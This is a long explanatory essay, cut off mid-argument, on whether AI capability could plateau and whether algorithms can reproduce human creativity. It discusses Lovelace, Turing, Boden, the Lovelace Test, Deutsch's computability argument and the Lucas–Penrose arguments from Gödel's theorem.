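# Could AI capability growth be limited, and can algorithms capture human creativity?

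## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. The companies that build the largest systems expect a great deal of them. The head of Anthropic, for example, has spoken of a "country of geniuses in a data center". A common reply is that this won't happen, because computers only follow algorithms, their training only optimises for a target, and human creativity comes from something that neither can capture. On this view, AI will level off, or at least fall short of what the companies selling it expect.

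Experimental History's blog essay *Infinite midwit* puts the view in everyday terms. Its writer, who occasionally checks whether the leading models could do the writer's own job, finds their grammar faultless and their ideas dull. The essay argues that nobody can state exactly what is wrong with the models' prose, and that this is "the wall" because "you can't minimize what you can't measure."

At least five claims travel together in this view, and any of them could be true while others are false:

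1. Human creativity is not reducible to any algorithm. No program, found or unfound, could reproduce it in full.
2. Optimisation in particular cannot produce it, whatever other kinds of program might do.
3. Today's AI systems lack it.
4. AI capability will plateau, meaning that its rate of growth will fall to near zero and stay there.
5. AI will fall short of what its builders have projected.

People who hold one of these views often reject another. Against Professional Philosophy's *Creativistic Philosophy* (2025) defends the sweeping view that every algorithm has blind spots that humans seem to escape. *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence* (Mappouras and Rossides, 2025) claims to prove that AI models can only display or recombine existing capabilities. *Infinite midwit* is more cautious and allows that a breakthrough might one day "harden" the squishy problems, though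 not as a continuation of present trends. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) argues only that current systems lack the highest kind of creativity, and proposes research that might change this.

None of the claims about creativity implies by itself that AI capability will plateau. A pocket calculator has no creativity and does arithmetic better than anyone alive. Even if no algorithm can reproduce human creativity, programs might likewise keep improving at finding software faults or designing molecules. To infer a plateau, one must also assume that progress on most tasks will soon require human-like creativity, and that nothing else, such as brute search or a person working alongside the machine, can substitute for it. Those assumptions may be true, but they are about tasks, so a theorem about human minds would not establish them.

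Or suppose that optimisation is the culprit. Karl Sims wrote a graphics program in 1991 that had no score to maximise: it showed twelve images at a time, a person picked one or two, and the program bred the next dozen from those. Builders who ran out of road with optimisation could try methods of that kind, so a plateau would follow only if the alternatives failed too. (In Sims's case they arguably lean on human taste, since a person does the choosing.)

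Judgments about what today's AI systems lack become outdated. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) judged that combining familiar ideas in fresh and apt ways was the hardest kind of creativity for AI, because no program had an ordinary adult's stock of concepts. Developers have since trained models on almost the whole web, and Franceschelli and Musolesi now accept that those models have this kind of creativity.

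Whether AI falls short of projections depends on the projection. A forecast of AI geniuses probably requires AI to have original ideas, while a forecast that AI will write most of a company's code could come true without any. AI progress can also miss a forecast without reaching a plateau. If AI's abilities double every year, they are still growing fast, even if the forecast was a doubling every four months.

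### Algorithms, optimisation and training

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that a machine can carry out without understanding them. Long division, as taught in school, is an example.

Some philosophers use "algorithm" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes Berys Gaut's view that an algorithm is an exact plan that fixes both the result and the route to it. He contrasts this with a heuristic, a rule of thumb like "season to taste" that leaves room for judgement. Following an algorithm in Gaut's sense excludes creativity almost by definition, since someone who knows the precise result in advance has nothing left to create. Computer programs need not be algorithms in this sense. They can draw random numbers, rewrite some of their own rules and produce results their programmers did not foresee. Harold Cohen, the painter who wrote the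 drawing program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. The objection that a computer can do only what its programmer tells it, which goes back to Ada Lovelace in 1843, is persuasive partly because of the narrow sense of the word.

Optimisation means adjusting a system step by step to raise its score on a stated target. For example, someone who nudges a shower tap until the water feels right is optimising. Optimisation on a computer always uses an algorithm, but many algorithms, such as long division, don't optimise anything. A limit on optimisation would therefore not apply to much of computing.

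Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their basic training is next-token prediction. Developers cut a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's billions of internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that really comes next. A phone keyboard that offers "you" after "thank" does the same on a small scale. In symbols, the probability that the model gives to a text of *T* tokens is a product with one factor for each token, given all the tokens before it:

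*p*(*x*₁ … *x*_T) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*_T | *x*₁ … *x*_T₋₁)

If the model gives "and" a probability of 0.4 after "salt", and "pepper" a probability of 0.9 after "salt and", then the probability of "and pepper" following "salt" is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Training raises such products across all the training text. To write something new, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

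A shorter stage of reinforcement learning usually follows. The model now produces whole answers, and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely and the kinds that earn low rewards less likely. The reward may reflect human ratings or some other property, such as correctness. Both stages are optimisation, but the first trains the model to match existing text, while the second trains it to produce output that scores well.

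The change matters because Franceschelli and Musolesi rest much of their case on the premise that a language model is a statistical model of human language and so stays within human limits. They make an exception for models that later training has pushed away from what they learned from people. This exception could be large. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first trained on 28.4 million moves from human games and then played about 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. Commentators found its style starkly unconventional. But this training relied on Go's rules to determine who won each game, so the example may not carry over to tasks without such a rule.

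Many systems now in use are agents, in which a program runs a language model in a loop. The program carries out the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a piece of code, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. An agent that tests its own code and tries again can succeed where the model alone would fail.

A checkable task is one whose result a machine can automatically mark right or wrong, such as Go, a sudoku or code that comes with tests. A judgement task, such as choosing what to say in a wedding toast, has no quick automatic check. *Infinite midwit* draws roughly this line when it contrasts finding the cube root of 38,126 with working out how to live a good life. Reinforcement learning suits checkable tasks because the check supplies the reward cheaply, whereas on judgement tasks developers have to pay people for ratings or find a substitute. The slogan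 about minimising and measuring is therefore too strong, since ratings do give developers something to measure. The open question is whether what raters prefer is any good. The essay's writer thinks it is not, at least on whether an idea is boring, which the writer believes neither a panel of experts nor a crowd can settle. Most jobs contain both kinds of task; programming, for example, involves judging whether a program is worth writing as well as testing whether it works.

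### New, valuable, and new to whom

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires a creative thing to be both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough. In an example from MIT Technology Review, a toddler at a piano may well hit a sequence of notes that nobody has played before without being creative in any meaningful sense. The value requirement is more disputed, because an ingenious instrument of torture looks creative but is not good. Gaut therefore requires only that the thing be good of its kind.

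Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist whose vocabulary has shaped much of the work on computer creativity, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A student who works out alone that free will is compatible with determinism has had a creative idea in the first sense, though philosophers have defended it for millennia. Similarly, the BACON programs of the 1970s and 1980s recovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data, which was new to the programs but already known to physicists. Both kinds of novelty are harder to establish for language models. If a model's training text covers most of the web, the idea may already be in that text, and we can't tell from the model's output alone.

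Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth speaks of sleep "that knits up the ravelled sleeve of care" or Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.

Exploratory creativity means finding something nobody had noticed within an accepted style or set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens, for example, described Scrooge by putting six adjectives in front of "old sinner", which English grammar had always allowed. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives AlphaGo's famous move 37, which followed the rules of Go, as a machine example.

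Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, making previously impossible ideas possible. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in its home key.

Boden admits that the boundary between exploring and transforming is blurry, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something the old rules forbade. The definition also doesn't exclude programs. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates all three kinds of creativity as search operations for a language model, in which transformation changes which solutions are allowed. A program can easily change a rule, but finding a change worth keeping is harder. For example, Sims's image-breeding program altered its pictures so drastically that it could never maintain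 a style.

Sceptics now tend to argue that AI lacks transformational creativity. When the language model GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, Franceschelli and Musolesi treated the result as an extension of what was known, not a change in the rules. They also concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, which makes their verdict on current systems difficult to confirm or refute. Even if they are right, AI could still do a lot of creative work. Boden estimates that the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do, including those who make history, is exploration. A lack of transformational creativity would lead to a plateau only if the growth of AI capability depended on the rare work that goes beyond exploration.

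### When the definition decides the answer

Many philosophers think creativity depends on how a product came about, as well as on whether it is new and valuable. Gaut imagines someone who knocks over some paints in a studio, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful and original picture. Gaut would not call that person creative, because the picture was pure luck. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call the requirement behind this intuition the Intentional Agency Condition, which says that a creative agent must be pursuing goals that it consciously represents and desires. The usual defence is that "creative" is a word of praise, and people do not earn praise by accident. Other writers require imagination, emotion or curiosity.

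Anyone who believes that creativity requires conscious goals, and that current AI has none, can conclude that AI is not creative without examining anything it has made. Pearson and colleagues describe a "denialist" camp that reasons this way and an "accommodationist" camp that would apply the word to AI. The two camps could agree about the quality of everything AI produces and still disagree about whether to call AI creative. Pearson and colleagues side with the accommodationists. They treat creativity as an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, and apparent intentions as one sign of that ability among others. They support this view partly with a count of the phrase "creative AI" in books, which rises steeply from about 2017. They acknowledge that some of those uses may come from writers who deny that AI can be creative. In any case, the count is evidence only of how people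 use the phrase.

Suppose a program with no intentions prints a correct proof of a famous conjecture. Someone who thinks creativity requires intentions will not call the program creative, but mathematicians will still have the proof. In this sense of the word, "AI is not creative" gives no reason to expect that AI will stop improving. In 2009, Boden similarly distinguished the philosophical question of whether a computer could "really" be creative, which she thought had no answer in sight, from the factual claim that a computer could never perform creatively, which she thought was false.

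The argument is only partly about words. If someone holds that good work requires intention or experience, the lack of it should show in the work. *Infinite midwit* argues that a machine's sentences come out lifeless because it can read the cookbook but cannot taste the meal. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that general intelligence depends on an agent setting its own goals and on a common sense that resists formal definition. Claims like these have consequences for performance, which people can observe.

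### What would have to level off

The word "plateau" is ambiguous because people often confuse an AI system's capability with its efficiency, cost or adoption. Capability is what a system can do at all. Efficiency concerns how much computing power it needs to do it, cost is what the user pays, and adoption is how widely people use it. If next year's best model could do nothing new but ran at a tenth of the price, capability would have stalled, even though the lower price might make the year feel like a boom.

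The opposite mistake is probably more common: seeing offices carry on much as before and concluding that the technology has stopped improving. *Infinite midwit* suggests that adoption might trail capability partly because a model can't lose its reputation over a botched analysis, as a statistician can, so whoever relied on the model takes the blame. The essay also says that online recruitment made it about a thousand times faster to find volunteers for psychology experiments, but expresses doubt that psychology advanced much as a result. If so, a shortage of volunteers was not what held the field back, and the lack of progress doesn't show that the recruitment software had reached its limits.

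Test scores can mislead in a similar way. A model that scores 100 per cent two years running may have improved a great deal in between, but the test can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score. Partly for this reason, some evaluators prefer to report a time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

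## Can a program originate anything?

The best-known source of the claim that no algorithm could reproduce human creativity is Ada Lovelace's commentary on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but nobody ever built at full scale. The engine would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace published her commentary, *Notes by the Translator*, in 1843 with her translation of an article about the design. Note G opens by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow a piece of mathematics, but could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

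Elsewhere in the notes, Lovelace suggested that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of any length if someone could express the relations between musical notes in its notation. She also pointed out that it could work through formulas nobody had worked through before. A person could even invent an arbitrary rule for a series and get numbers that nobody would have thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. So she accepted that the engine could print results new to everyone, but she denied that it could supply the method, which had to come from a person who already knew the steps.

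### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's remark a century later. Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but this did not show that such a machine was impossible. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed, and the right program, it could mimic any other digital machine. If any digital computer can originate things, the Analytical Engine could therefore do so too.

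Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything "really new" by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not come from a seed planted by a teacher, or from well-known general principles. His question is a problem for anyone who thinks that human originality comes from nowhere. It doesn't show that machines are original, because possibly neither people nor machines are.

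Turing preferred a version of the objection on which a machine can never "take us by surprise". *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes this view to him, but he raised it in order to reject it. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he was hurried and careless in calculating what they would do. That is a weak reply. A man who forgets which coat he left his keys in will be surprised to find them, but the coat has not originated anything. Turing expected critics to say that the creative act was his own, and he answered that noticing a surprise takes the same mental act whether a person, a book or a machine caused it. He was probably right, but if books and coats can surprise us too, surprise is a poor test of origination.

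He then argued, more convincingly, that people wrongly assume a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, and so see no merit in working them out. Mathematics is the obvious counterexample, because a theorem follows from axioms that everyone in the field already knows, yet finding the proof can take centuries. This is why machine-found proofs matter to this argument.

Turing's strongest reply concerns machines that learn. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher would know little about what went on inside the machine, so Turing thought Lovelace's phrase about knowing how to order it looked strange in this case. He explained that a machine's rules could change if fixed rules governed the rewriting of temporary ones, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Language models work in roughly this way. Engineers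 write the training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose. Nobody knows how to write step-by-step instructions for composing a decent limerick on any subject, but engineers do know how to order a computer to learn from limericks.

If Lovelace's remark means that a programmer must know the steps a program follows, learning machines are counterexamples. But a defender of Lovelace can still say that the people who wrote the training text supplied those steps.

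### The Lovelace Test

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought Turing's reply about surprise was "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. They argued that computers do things their users did not intend because users are careless or hardware fails, and that none of this amounts to originating something. *The Turing Test* responds that people originate something in almost every conversation, since they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. It leaves open whether a computer could do the same. Chatbots now routinely produce such sentences, so anyone who still denies that they originate things must mean something more demanding by "originate".

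Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to say what. They wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, because they thought it rewarded programmers for trickery. Their alternative looks at what the designer of a program understands about its output. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions. A program passes if:

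1. it produces some output;
2. it produced the output by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke;
3. its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

A trained neural network, such as a language model, easily meets the first two conditions. Even a model that picks its words at random can repeat a run if engineers save the random numbers.

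Whether the network meets the third condition depends on what "explain" means. If an engineer can explain a line of a poem by replaying every multiplication that led to it, the network fails, but so does every other program. Riedl reports a standing criticism that anyone with the resources to build a program can, given time, also explain its output and, for a learning system, work out what data would have led to it. If explaining instead means giving reasons a person could follow for why the model chose one word over another, designers usually can't do it, so the network meets the condition. However, so does a network that mistakes a bus for an ostrich for reasons nobody can find. The three conditions do not require the output to be new or good.

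Bringsjord discussed the problem in an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), on a site whose publisher is committed to "human exceptionalism". He conceded that AI developers could claim to meet the third condition by calling their systems black boxes, but he still refused to pass AlphaGo, the Go program. Perfect play in Go is easy to define, he said, and a simple search would find it given enough time, so it doesn't matter that nobody can follow how the program approximates it. He said he would take notice of a novel "of the right sort", once he had checked that nobody had stored passages in the machine beforehand.

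This rules out the ostrich, but only by adding three requirements: people must have no algorithm for the task, the product must be good, and the machine must not have copied it. These requirements already exclude most of what the test is meant to exclude, and it isn't clear what the condition about explanation still adds. Oddly, that condition also means that a model that wrote a fine novel would stop passing the test if researchers later worked out how it had done so, even though the novel had not changed. By the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience of Flannery O'Connor, whose sentences Bringsjord offered as an example of genuine creativity, would show that she had originated nothing.

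Riedl's own test omits the condition. An evaluator picks a kind of work and a list of requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee vetoes any requirement that is unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator adds one requirement per round until the system fails, and the system's score is the average round in which it fails across many evaluators. In 2014 Riedl judged that no story generator could pass, mainly because most of them needed someone to describe the story's world in advance. Current chatbots will write the talking-cat story on request. Since the test requires only amateur work and artistic merit doesn't count, this shows that they can meet a new combination of requirements, and Bringsjord's novel remains a harder challenge.

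### Does a model only recombine its training data?

Critics of language models now tend to say that the human source of a model's output is its training text. A forum post that draws on the physicist David Deutsch, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, argues that the models "remix what exists in their training corpus", whereas people invent explanations that no past data contained. *Creativity in AI* is more cautious, treating it as unsettled whether impressive outputs come from real generalisation or from a strong memory combined with interpolation (filling in between known examples). It also notes that models occasionally copy long stretches of their training text.

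The claim that a model can only "recombine" its training data is worth testing if it means that the model can join and vary the ideas in that data but cannot form a concept that the data lacks. "Recombine" could also mean rearranging letters, which every English novelist does, or only reproducing passages from the training text, in which case a single new sentence from a model refutes the claim.

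This may describe people too. Demis Hassabis, a former neuroscientist who runs Google DeepMind, published a study in 2007 of patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. According to Albergotti (2026) in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, the study found that memory and imagination seemed to share a mechanism, with imagination recombining pieces of the past into something new.

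Hassabis nevertheless thinks that current AI lacks true creativity, and he has proposed testing this by giving a model only the evidence that was available to Einstein and seeing whether it rediscovers relativity. Albergotti reports the likely answer as "Probably not." If no later physics had leaked into the training text and no prompt had hinted at the answer, a pass would be strong evidence that the model was doing more than recombining what it was trained on. A failure would be harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist of Einstein's day had the same evidence and did not find the theory either.

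Unsolved problems allow a similar check without purging the training text. If specialists have failed for decades to prove a conjecture and a model proves it, the proof was probably not in the text it was trained on. The model may still have assembled the proof from known techniques, as human mathematicians often do. The result would therefore make copying unlikely, but it would not show whether the model had formed a new concept.

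Researchers can also control the training data completely by working with small models. For example, they could train a network on thousands of sums while withholding every sum that contains 57. If the network then adds 57 to other numbers correctly, it has learned something more general than a list of answers. Success would show generalisation on a small scale, but not the ability to originate a theory like relativity. *Creativity in AI* cites work in which the language models of the time failed at tasks that required combining simpler parts, and these failures support the critic's view, at least for those models.

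Not all training data comes from people. AlphaGo's games against itself and the reinforcement learning of language models both train a system on its own output. If such a system recombines its training data, it is partly building on its own earlier work.

The objection bears on what AI will be able to do only if its defenders name in advance a result that recombination could not produce. Otherwise, after any success, they can say it was recombination.

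### The case that creativity is a program

The argument that all human creativity must be computable starts from computation and physics, since evidence about current models could never establish it. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a universal machine can compute every function "which would naturally be regarded as computable" (Turing, quoted in Bishop, 2020). It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "naturally" has no mathematical definition.

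The thesis alone has no implications for brains. Someone can accept it and still hold that writing a symphony is not computing a function. Bishop states the further step conditionally, saying that if computers can adequately model the brain, it should be possible to program them to act like minds.

Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, asserts the "if". In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School also carries, he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in as much detail as anyone likes, whatever the laws of physics require objects to do. Spelled out, the argument runs:

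1. Whatever a creative person does, a physical system does it. (The system may include the person's body and surroundings as well as the brain.)
2. Given enough time and memory, a computer can simulate any physical system as finely as desired.
3. So there is some program that would do what the creative person does.

Turing argued that a digital computer, which works in discrete steps, could imitate the continuous nervous system without predicting exactly what a given brain will do next. Such prediction might never be possible, because a tiny error in the size of a nerve impulse could make a large difference later on. His example was an analogue calculating machine that returns slightly varying values for pi. A digital computer can't predict which value will come next, but it can choose at random among 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 in suitable proportions, and an observer would struggle to tell the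 two machines apart. Likewise, a simulated composer only has to write a symphony that the real composer might have written, even if it isn't the one the real composer would have written next.

People could print and read a simulated poet's poems whether or not the poet felt anything. A critic may say that it would feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet, and the argument doesn't settle whether the critic is right.

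A critic who grants that people are physical must therefore deny the second premise and hold that something in the brain follows laws no computer can simulate. Bringsjord accepts this view and co-wrote a book subtitled *A Defence of Uncomputable Cognition*. Others argue for it from theorems of logic, an approach Turing called the mathematical objection.

Deutsch wrote that the premise was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation, as quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the essay. Such a proof has to assume some theory of physics, so it cannot rule out that the true laws are different. The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) suggests a simpler argument, that if a brain can do something, it seems natural that a machine could too. This is plausible but proves less, because a brain might be a kind of machine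 that no digital computer can imitate, as the critic believes. Still, the critic seems to need a physical process that nobody has identified, while known physics is enough for Deutsch's argument.

The conclusion is also limited to the existence of a program, which might take more time and memory to run than anyone will ever have. It does not imply that training on text, or optimisation of any kind, would find the program.

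### Why Deutsch doubts current methods

Deutsch draws the same distinction. He believes that creativity must be a program and that nobody knows which one. In 2012 he wrote that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can think as generally as people do, had made no progress in six decades. He has since told The Spectator that existing large language models "are not the way to achieve it."

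Deutsch's reason comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), scientific theories are bold conjectures that people test against evidence but do not derive from it. Deutsch applies this idea to ordinary learning too. In Sana Labs' interview *David Deutsch*, he argued that one person cannot transfer knowledge directly to another. Listeners have to guess what speakers mean from their behaviour, so everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language. If knowledge grows this way, extracting patterns from data looks like the wrong place to start.

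Popper is right that evidence alone can't pick a theory, since many theories fit any given body of evidence. It's less clear that this counts against language models. A system trained on the data might still guess a theory that doesn't follow from the data, and physicists also spend years absorbing what others have written before they guess. A language model can generate a thousand candidate explanations, and another program can test them and discard the failures, which looks a good deal like conjecture and criticism.

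Deutsch would probably answer that people chose the problem. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he contends that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. Researchers can investigate whether AI systems can pick problems worth solving. But Deutsch also holds that one can't test for general intelligence the way one tests software, which makes it hard to say what result would change his mind.

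Turing expected learning to be the practical route to a machine that could pass for human in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and estimated that about sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to write the whole program, so he wanted a quicker method. Deutsch agrees that such a program is possible but disagrees about how to find it. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's notes on a talk he gave in Cambridge, records him as calling AGI inevitable but very hard, and as insisting that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On that view, AI could keep improving for decades at what it already does without getting any closer to producing a new explanation of anything.

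## Do theorems about logic and computation show that human thought is not algorithmic?

Deutsch's argument that creativity is a program assumes that a computer can simulate whatever a brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a theorem of logic published by Kurt Gödel in 1931 refutes this assumption.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements to start from, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, a standard system for the whole numbers, is an example. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any system F that meets three conditions:

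- F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A computer could list everything F proves, one statement after another.
- F contains a certain amount of arithmetic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that every such system's language contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns claims about what F can prove into claims about numbers. He then constructed a formula, called the Gödel sentence G(F), that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F proved G(F), it could also prove, by arithmetic on the code numbers, that a proof of G(F) exists. That amounts to proving that G(F) is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

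Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system F of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Aaronson gives an example in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*. A program goes through all the proofs in F one by one and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If F is consistent, the program will run forever, but F cannot prove that it will.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the first theorem to machines that produce truths of arithmetic:

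1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions.
2. Someone with enough paper and patience could write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
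4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine cannot do everything a mind can do, and the same goes for any other machine.

Lucas answered that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't defeat his argument, because it creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Building in a procedure that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever would still leave the system incomplete, because a finite rule would have to specify the procedure. Making the machine choose at random among permitted steps doesn't help either, because its possible results are still theorems of the system.

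Turing had already objected in 1950 that each such success is a "petty triumph" over one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas thought this missed the point. In his view, a mechanist must first name a particular machine that is supposed to match a human mind, and Lucas then has to find only one thing that a person can do and this machine can't. He is right that one difference would be enough, however trivial, but his argument depends on whether he can find one for every machine the mechanist names.

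### Where critics say it breaks

Step 4 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, points out that Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so a machine programmed with Peano arithmetic can prove it too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Most mathematicians would vouch for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but it is much less clear that anyone could do so for a system as complicated as a brain.

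The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers challenged Lucas on consistency, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. If people are formal systems, then by the second theorem they can't prove their own consistency, even if they are consistent. Lucas replied that the theorem rules out only a formal proof inside the system. He argued that people can have good informal reasons to believe they are consistent, and can resolve to remove any contradiction they find. But that resolution doesn't show that no contradictions remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until mathematicians found a contradiction in it.

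Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply. Turing made the related point that people make mistakes too. Lucas answered that a formal system containing a contradiction can prove anything, whereas sane people won't assert just anything. He thought human inconsistencies were mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. This was a reasonable reply in 1961, when the machines being discussed were theorem-provers. But a language model is also a machine, and it sometimes contradicts itself without going on to assert just anything, because it doesn't draw every logical consequence of what it has written. Lucas could say that the model's corrected output would be consistent and so have a Gödel sentence, but he would then need to know what the corrected output would be, for both the model and the person.

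Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. To write down a Gödel sentence for a system, a person has to understand how the system works. Human arithmetical ability might follow an algorithm too complex for anyone to grasp its specification. In that case people would be machines without knowing which machines they were, and Lucas could never write down the Gödel sentence his argument needs. Lucas responded that other mathematicians and computers could help him. Their help would make the task easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the task is possible. In *Satan stultified* (2003), a rejoinder first published in 1968, Lucas accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument needs some philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

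People also seem to have blind spots of this kind. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and consistently assert it. Nobody concludes that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. This example is also a problem for *Creativistic Philosophy*, the 2025 restatement that finds blind spots in every algorithm. Its claim about algorithms may be correct, but its contrast with people holds only if someone can show that people have no blind spots.

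Other critics object to how much Lucas idealises people. David Boyer noted that a person says only a finite number of things in a lifetime, so a program could contain them all. Lucas replied that the issue is what a person *could* do, not what they actually do before dying. This seems fair, but it means Lucas is comparing an immortal, error-free mathematician with an immortal, error-free machine, and nobody has observed either.

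### Penrose's version

Penrose came to the subject as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, when he sat in on a logic course. He recalls in Penrose (1996), a reply to nine reviewers, that his view had been close to what people now call strong AI until Gödel's theorem changed his mind. He defended the argument in the books *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

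His basic version uses computer programs in place of formulas. Some programs never stop, such as one that looks for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Suppose mathematicians have a procedure A for recognising such programs. Number all the programs that take a single number as input C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Given the numbers *q* and *n*, A stops only if program C_q would run forever on input *n*. A may fail to reach a verdict, but it never gives a wrong one, so logicians call it sound. Then:

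1. Running A on the pair (*n*, *n*) requires only one number as input, so this is itself one of the listed programs. Call it C_k.
2. Give C_k its own number as input. C_k(*k*) is now the same computation as A(*k*, *k*).
3. If this computation stopped, A would have given the verdict that C_k(*k*) runs forever, which would be wrong.
4. Since A is never wrong, the computation runs forever. A person has just worked this out, but A never reaches the verdict.

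Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't find out what is true by following a "knowably sound algorithm". The word "knowably" makes this more careful than Lucas's conclusion. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (1995) accepts Penrose's conclusion but sees no threat to AI in it, because people's reasoning might follow a sound algorithm that they can't recognise as sound.

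To exclude this, Penrose argued that people would recognise the algorithm. They would see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, because it is hard to believe that mathematicians rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers replied that the algorithm needn't look like a list of axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". A logician could translate the simulation into axioms and rules, but some of the rules might be as complicated as the brain.

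Penrose answered that such an algorithm is logically possible but far-fetched. It would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and the ability to answer those can't have helped our remote ancestors survive. He thought it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general quality of understanding, which he took to be non-computational. But natural selection could also have favoured a general ability to learn that is computational, with advanced mathematics as a by-product. Language models show that something like this can happen, since they learned to do mathematics without anyone writing out the steps.

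### The second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument that most reviewers missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect an algorithm and see that it is sound. Chalmers summarises it roughly as follows, with "I am F" as shorthand for "the system F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning":

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound, so the larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too.
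3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence, by Gödel's theorem.
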